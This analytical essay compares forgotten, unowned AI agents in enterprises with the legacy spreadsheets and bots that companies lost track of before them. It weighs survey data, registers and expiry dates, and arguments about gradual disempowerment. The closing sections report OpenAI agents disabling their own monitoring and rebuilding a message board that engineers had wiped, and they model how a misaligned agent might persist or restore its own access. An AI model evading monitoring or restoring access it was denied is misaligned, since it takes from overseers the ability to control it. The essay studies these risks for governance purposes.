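Estimates of harm vary even more. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year, and all of those reported some effect on the business. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the security company Zenity, nearly half reported incidents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm EMA for Cequence Security. In that survey, 65% said agents had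 acted beyond their intended scope, but only 29% of respondents reported a measurable effect on the organization.

In Token Security's survey, 65% of organizations reported harm from agents, compared with 29% in Cequence's. The two surveys probably used different thresholds for harm. People who cite such surveys can also inflate the figures. Simko writes that one in three enterprises reports financial losses from agents, but the 35% in Token Security's survey is apparently a share of the organizations that had an incident, which would be about 23% of all respondents.

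None of these surveys shows how many agents are unsanctioned. Respondents answered for whole organizations, so a bank with one unknown agent counts the same as a bank with 5,000.

### Agents that have stopped running

Arrakis Security, another company that sells protection against risky agents, analyzed thousands of agents in its customers' working systems over 12 weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). Of the agents that were switched on, 76% had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections.

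Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), which carries the company's press release, calls the whole 76% dormant. Pogorelec points out that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly. A weekly or monthly agent that works normally is never idle for 60 days, but a quarterly agent checked on a random day has about a one-in-three chance of having been idle that long, as the table shows.

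| How often the agent runs | Chance it has been idle for 60 days | Chance it has been idle for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0% | 0% |
| Quarterly | 34% | 0% |
| Yearly | 84% | 51% |

Even if every agent in the sample ran quarterly, only about a third would look idle at 60 days. Regular schedules therefore can't explain most of the 76% unless many agents run only once or twice a year. Some agents run only when triggered by an event, such as a supplier changing its bank details, and could be idle for months and still matter. The 44% is the better estimate of abandonment, but it may also include some of these event-triggered agents.

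The sample limits what one can conclude about other companies. Arrakis's customers may have bought its product because they had lost track of their agents, and a few large customers could account for most of the agents. Arrakis also has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. But the date of an agent's last run comes from system records, so this is firmer evidence than the surveys, which rely on people's opinions.

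Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that when people stop using an agent "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". That is plausible, but the published figures cover when agents last ran, not who was responsible for them. Many of the agents may have been approved, so the figures are evidence of abandonment more than of shadow AI.

An idle agent can still do harm if someone starts it. About a quarter of the idle agents, or roughly 19% of all the agents Arrakis examined, would start when they received a message at a particular web address, without checking who had sent it. An outsider who learned the address could start the agent, which would still have all the access it had when somebody last needed it. Separately, 19% of the agents used keys or tokens that never expired.

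The growth model leaves abandoned items out of its total. This makes sense for modeling growth, because an agent that doesn't run can't create anything. But it understates the security risk, because the company still has to protect those items' passwords.

Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In the EMA survey, organizations had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent trials. According to the report, many never cleaned up afterwards, even though the trials had working credentials. The Token Security survey found that companies take more care when setting up agents than when retiring them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% clearly documented their agents' purpose and 68% reviewed their agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal procedure for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them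 fully.

### Registers, sponsors and expiry dates

Most proposed remedies would assign a person to each agent from the start. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that whenever an agent is created, it should be given an owner and a written purpose, and its permissions should be reviewed. This would produce the kind of inventory that companies have tried to make for spreadsheets, except that each agent would be listed before it was used. The approach can work where employees build agents on a platform the company controls, because the platform can block an agent's creation until someone fills in the form, but it can't stop employees from writing scripts on their laptops.

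A stricter version gives each agent its own account, which opens only after a named employee accepts responsibility as its sponsor. When that employee leaves, somebody else has to take over or the account closes. Under this rule, the insurance company would have had to find a new sponsor when the colleague left, while he could still explain what the agent did.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that products for managing agents' identities, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes a legal register that ties every agent to an identified person or company and includes a way to cancel the agent's authority. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person behind every consequential decision, including the standing instructions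 that agents carry out. It also calls for evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, which a name in a register doesn't provide.

The number of software accounts is an obstacle to all of this. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that accounts and keys for software outnumber those for people by more than 80 to one. Only some of them belong to agents, but if each needed a sponsor, the average employee would be responsible for more than 80. Most people would approve whatever appeared on the list, and the register would be full of owners in name only, like the colleague who pressed a button once a month.

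Kurtz and Krawiecka prefer to give an agent access only for the length of a task and then withdraw it automatically. An abandoned agent would then have no working password. But an agent that runs every night needs some system to grant it access every night. If that system grants access without a person's approval, the agent can keep running without an owner.

An expiry date deals with that case by stopping the agent unless somebody decides to keep it. Without one, the agent runs until somebody decides to stop it, and managers have good reasons to put that decision off. Like a trial switch-off, an expiry date can miss a rare use, so the company should disable the agent first and delete it much later. Owners may also renew everything by habit, much as the owners of Microsoft's idle servers tended to say they still needed them.

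Sponsors of this kind are far from universal. In the EMA survey, 54.5% of organizations required a separate identity for every agent and enforced the rule, and another 32% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. The Cloud Security Alliance's January survey had a lower figure, 36%, perhaps because it covered the identities agents used rather than the rules. An agent can also have a separate identity without having a sponsor. In the EMA survey, 47% of organizations had no reliable inventory of agents, so they could not check that each one had an owner.

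Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well any of these remedies works. Token Security sells software that finds agents, enforces ownership and can act automatically when an agent is no longer needed, but Simko gives no results from customers. Blycha and colleagues list testing among their open questions. An employer with a few hundred agents could give a random half of them expiry dates, then count after a year how many idle agents in each half still had access and how often an expiry interrupted someone's work.

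Until someone does, the growth model can roughly estimate the effect of expiry dates. Suppose the company that loses 5% of its items a month makes every item expire after six months, and owners renew half of them. The share that disappears rises to about 15% a month, which brings the company back below the threshold. But expiry dates only work on items the company knows about. If it knew about a third of them, the overall share would be between 8% and 9%. That is less than the 10% by which the items reproduce, so their number would keep growing.

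## Where the precedent does and does not fit AI agents

Spreadsheets and bots became hard to remove, though nobody intended it, because their owners left, nobody had listed what depended on them, and a manager who switched one off took a risk now for a benefit that came later. The same could easily happen to AI agents. If companies leave software running that nobody understands, a *misaligned* agent, meaning one that pursues aims its operators don't share, might stay in place without having to resist anybody.

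The prediction about neglect rests mostly on facts about people. Staff will keep changing jobs and managers will keep putting off awkward decisions, whatever software is running. The worry about misaligned agents also depends on what agents are like, and we can learn much less about that from spreadsheets. "Hard to remove" also needs qualification, since organizations discontinued 15 of the 27 shadow systems that Fürstenau and colleagues studied.

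### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI systems even if no AI tries to take it. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI fills more of these roles, that need weakens, and so do formal checks such as voting and consumer choice. Each decision to hand over a task may be sensible, because an organization that refuses could fall behind its competitors. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. Using AI to supervise AI would make people depend on it even more. The conference version, *Position* (2025), is openly an argument rather than a measurement.

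A manager who keeps an unexplained program is a small example of the same mechanism, because her choice is reasonable but the company still loses some control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument to institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it without malice. The address bot removed the insurance clerk's judgment in this way, and the clerk now sees only the forms that break a rule.

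But a company that is afraid to switch off a bot has not been disempowered in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people must lose their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back, so dependence, temporary delegation or an interruption of control isn't enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) makes a related distinction for individuals who use language models. Deferring to a model is not in itself a problem, but it becomes one if it distorts what they believe, value or do. By either standard, the episodes with spreadsheets and bots are cases of dependence. Fannie Mae took 21 years to find the fault in its 1983 program, but it could then work out the damage.

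### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of several replies to *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. It argues that even if AI does all the work, the people who own the companies still collect the income and can ask well-aligned AI systems to warn them of trouble. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

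A commenter under the LessWrong post *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing but still get paid. This is a good objection to treating lack of understanding as loss of control, since it shows that people can benefit from something they don't understand. However, shareholders have audited accounts, a share price and a vote. A finance team that pastes in an analyst's total has no second figure to compare it with, so it could go on using a wrong number for years.

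One of the paper's co-authors replied in the same discussion that he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it made an AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers would. His reply is the closest link between the paper and the worry about a misaligned agent in a neglected part of a company. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* says that readers too often reduce the paper's argument to a more familiar story about AI risk. This criticism is fair, because the paper's main claim would hold even if every agent did what its operators asked.

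*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. In the case of the gene names, biologists had a warning in 2004, but the naming committee changed the names only about 16 years later. People did respond, but slowly, even though the problem was easy to explain and nobody had an interest in keeping it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, conflict and reversal, which have often changed the course of earlier technologies. Home-made software also met plenty of resistance, from IT departments, auditors and eventually Congress, but much of it came after a loss, and it concentrated on financial reporting. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social forces at work, so including more of these forces wouldn't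 necessarily make the scenarios more optimistic.

By contrast, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions were ever healthy enough to correct themselves. JPMorgan was not in January 2012, when nobody checked progress on the plan that was supposed to make the risk model safe. If that is typical, organizations that adopt AI agents will already have poor control over their software.

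### Three ways to read the history

Some readers will take the history as a warning of worse to come, because companies lost track of spreadsheets even though people had to build every one. Agents act with their users' access rights and leave more automation behind, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that they can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), ten specialists described their worries about companies with thousands of agents. One, in healthcare, explained that someone who is allowed to see patients' records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't, and the colleague can then see the records through the agent. Others feared that changing one agent would have unpredictable effects on agents connected to it, or that an agent would keep giving itself tasks with no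 clear owner to stop it. Elsayed and Jones work for a company that sells tools for governing AI, and they report what the specialists feared without counting how often it has happened.

The history can also be reassuring. Companies have run on unchecked spreadsheets for forty years, most of the errors did little damage, and JPMorgan survived a loss of $6.2 billion. At least one very large public body has also shown that it can get rid of an AI system when it has to. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to lift some of the limits on military use of its Claude models. Claude was by then part of several systems, including Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was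 about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, in a fast-tracked migration due to finish by October. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reported on 6 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The target had been the end of August, but the move was delayed because Claude was in so many systems.

Eight months is quick for an organization of that size, but the department knew the supplier's name, had an order from the top and could turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI for replacements. A company with an agent that nobody remembers building has none of those advantages. The department also reduced its dependence on Anthropic but probably not on AI. The argument that firms coped relies on surviving firms, and Knight Capital lost its independence within a year.

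The third view is that the history is misleading because agents are a different kind of thing. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the usual controls are designed for either a person, whom the company hires and trains, or a program, whose possible actions anyone can find by reading its code. An agent is neither, and it may keep trying after an error message that would normally make a person stop. If they are right, a company could follow every lesson of the spreadsheet era, by locking cells, keeping a version history and naming an owner, and still not control its agents. The difference could also help, because people can ask an agent in plain English what it is for, which they could never do with a spreadsheet.

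### Comparing the features

The three views disagree about how similar agents are to older automation, which can be checked one feature at a time.

| Feature | Spreadsheet or bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What reading it reveals | Every step it can take | Its instructions and tools, but not its choices |
| Same input twice | Almost always the same result | Possibly a different result |
| A change in its surroundings | It stops, or carries on wrongly | It may adapt |
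| Faults in common with others | Those of the shared program | Those of the shared model, including its judgment |
| Cost of leaving it running | Almost nothing | Usually a charge for each use |
| Efforts to stay in place | None | Usually none, but not certainly |

If a task takes eight steps and an agent can choose from ten tools at each step, there are 100 million possible sequences, before counting everything it might type into each tool. Most would make no sense and the agent would never choose them, but nobody can read through the list to be sure. The analyst's workbook can be read through, but this has protected spreadsheets less than one might expect. JPMorgan's faulty formula stayed visible and uncorrected for months because nobody worked through it.

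Testing is harder when results vary. If a bot mishandles a certain kind of form, it does so every time, so one test with that form exposes the fault. If an agent mishandles it once in 200 attempts, there is a 61% chance that 100 tests will all miss the fault. Older software could vary too. The chemists' script gave different answers on different computers, but they could trace the cause to one line.

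Agents' ability to adapt may matter most for ownership, because the less often an agent fails, the more likely it is to have lost its owner by the time it does. In the earlier example of a company's first ten bots, each bot broke about four times a year. This was a nuisance, but it meant that every three months somebody had to find out who was responsible for the bot and whether anyone still needed it. Suppose an agent copes with 95% of the changes that break a bot, so that it fails only once in five years on average. If 15% of owners leave each year and nobody replaces them, 4% of the bots would lose their owner in the three months between failures, while 56% of the agents would lose theirs in five years.

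Companies could never rely on visible failures to alert them to problems. Spreadsheets and bots can both go wrong silently, and Knight's staff ignored 97 emails. An agent that adapts correctly to a change is also better than a bot that stops. A company could keep some of the warning it got when bots stopped by telling its agents to stop and ask whenever a system they use has changed, at least for important tasks, but it would lose some of the convenience it bought the agents for.

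Spreadsheets had shared faults too, since every copy of Excel turned SEPT2 into a date. But people made most of their mistakes separately. The insurance analyst might forget to subtract cancelled policies without an analyst at another insurer doing the same. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of misreading an unusual invoice. If their errors are independent, about ten will misread it, and somebody will probably notice and warn the others. If their errors coincide perfectly, there is a 99% chance that none will misread it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is still ten, but the company gets no warning from small failures. Real agents must fall between these extremes, because they have different instructions and data even when they use the same model.

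Coinciding errors also make it less effective to use one agent to check another. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, only 16% get past both, but if they use the same model and miss exactly the same errors, 40% do. However, a supplier can correct a shared fault once for everyone, which was never possible with thousands of separate workbooks.

Running costs can make a forgotten agent easier to notice than a forgotten spreadsheet. The spreadsheet costs almost nothing to keep and will probably still open in twenty years. An agent that uses an online model works only while someone pays for it and the supplier still offers the model, so the company has a chance to notice the agent when the bill arrives or the supplier withdraws the model. However, one bill may cover hundreds of agents, and an agent that uses a model stored on the company's own computers produces no such bill.

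### AI as a reader of old files

Language models can produce more automation, but they can also help explain the automation that already exists. At an invented price of ten cents a file, a model could describe all 39,000 spreadsheets in the two administrative units for $3,900. A person spending five minutes on each would need nearly two years. For the analyst's workbook, the model could list the inputs, explain each formula and point out that the sum leaves out the new column. It couldn't determine that the finance team pastes the total into a report, because the file doesn't record that.

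In tests from 2026, the agents that Gilat and colleagues studied found most of the likely owners, but language models missed most of the errors that Tracelight had planted in complex workbooks. Some of these models already have stronger successors, so the scores are probably out of date. They still suggest that it will be easier to get a description of an old file than an assurance that the file is right.

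For program code, Canale and Soulis cite two experiments. In a randomized trial, experienced developers working on mature code took 19% longer with AI assistance. In an earlier experiment, programmers with a well-defined new task were 55.8% faster with it. Both experiments used much weaker tools than today's, so the sizes of the effects are of little use now. But if AI still helps more with writing new code than with changing old code, companies will add automation faster than they come to understand what they have. If newer models have closed that gap, the backlog of poorly understood automation could shrink.

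Wrong descriptions could also do harm. If 10% of the 39,000 were wrong, managers would have 3,900 false descriptions and no way to identify them. Before relying on the descriptions, the organization could have people check a random sample of 200, which is enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. It should check the business-critical files separately and more thoroughly.

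People may also stop learning how their files work if they can always ask. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models how this could lock people in. The benefit of delegating to AI is

*P* / *C* + *r* × *n*

where *P* is the chance of a good result, *C* is the effort it takes, *n* is the number of people who delegate and *r* is the extra benefit to each from others doing the same. Beyond a certain number of users, *P* starts to fall, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

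Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to check a workbook by hand and gets it right 95% of the time, while AI takes half an hour of her time and gets it right 80% of the time. Ignoring *r*, the model gives 0.095 for checking by hand and 1.6 for using AI. The AI's success rate would have to fall below 5% before she went back to checking by hand, and by then she might have forgotten how.

This result depends on ignoring the work that mistakes cause. If a wrong answer causes 100 hours of work, checking by hand takes 15 hours on average (10 + 5% × 100) and using AI takes 20.5 (0.5 + 20% × 100), so checking by hand is better. The model therefore describes someone who saves the time but doesn't have to deal with the mistakes. The insurance analyst was in that position when she built her workbook.

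### What persistence says about an agent's aims

Spreadsheets, scripts and bots stayed in use for years even though they had no goals. So if an agent is still running long after anyone needed it, the most likely explanation is that nobody switched it off. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is misaligned, and 95% of misaligned agents and 90% of the others are still in place after two years. Finding a particular agent still in place would then be very weak evidence of misalignment, raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 950.

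*The Veto Variable* (2026) supports the same caution on different grounds. It argues that people can keep formal authority but lose real control in two ways. Competition among many systems can cause the loss without any of them intending it, or a single AI system can come to treat human vetoes as obstacles to the goal it was given. In the paper's model, the second can happen even if the goal isn't a bad one. Since either cause can produce the same loss of control, the loss alone doesn't show which one was responsible.

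An agent's behavior when someone tries to stop it is more informative. Suppose that after an agent's access is removed, it returns without anyone's approval in 0.1% of ordinary cases, perhaps because of a backup or a badly written retry, and in 20% of cases with a misaligned agent. An unapproved return would then raise the chance of misalignment from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6. An innocent explanation would still be more likely, but the company would have good reason to investigate.

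Real incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an earlier case at OpenAI, in which engineers wiped a message board that agents had built during evaluations, and the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. A deleted spreadsheet doesn't come back like that. But if a message board was still useful for the agents' task, they may have rebuilt it for that reason and not to preserve themselves.

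A misaligned agent might need to do very little to stay in place, because the organization's own habits could keep it running. It would then look like every other neglected agent, and its lack of resistance would be weak evidence about its aims. An agent without an owner can still lose its access when an account closes or a supplier withdraws a model. Neglect is mainly a problem because nobody is watching what the agent does in the meantime.

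With an agent, a trial switch-off therefore shows whether it stays off, as well as who depends on it. Limiting each agent's access also helps, because it works whatever the agent's aims are. Oswal and Cadeddu think well-aligned agents need such limits as much as any others.

### Observations that would settle the matter

The three views differ in their predictions about agents, but they mostly agree about what has happened so far, so more stories about spreadsheets won't show which is right.

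| Observation | If the history warns of worse | If it reassures | If it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without an owner after two years, compared with bots | Clearly more | About as many, or fewer | Could be either |
| Effort to retire an agent, with AI's help | More than for a bot | Less, and falling | Unrelated to what made bots hard to retire |
| Whether age and a missing owner predict trouble | Yes, more strongly than for bots | Yes, about as strongly | Hardly at all |
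| Causes of serious incidents | Neglect on a larger scale | Neglect on a familiar scale | Causes that bots never had, such as coinciding errors |

Data on dormant agents don't cover ownership, so they can't fill in the first row. A group of companies could list their new agents and new bots in the same month, then check two years later which still had owners. If 40% of the bots and 55% of the agents had no owner by then, a sample of about 170 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

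Researchers could measure coinciding errors more quickly by giving the same 500 unusual invoices to pairs of agents, some pairs on the same model and some on different ones. If each agent misreads 10% of the invoices and their errors are independent, both agents in a pair will misread about five of the same invoices. If pairs on the same model both misread 40, a company with 1,000 agents on that model should plan for large and sudden failures.

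To learn about agents' aims, companies would need to keep records whenever they retire an agent. They could note whether its access returned and who or what restored it. They should do the same for a comparison group of ordinary scripts, to learn how often access returns by accident.
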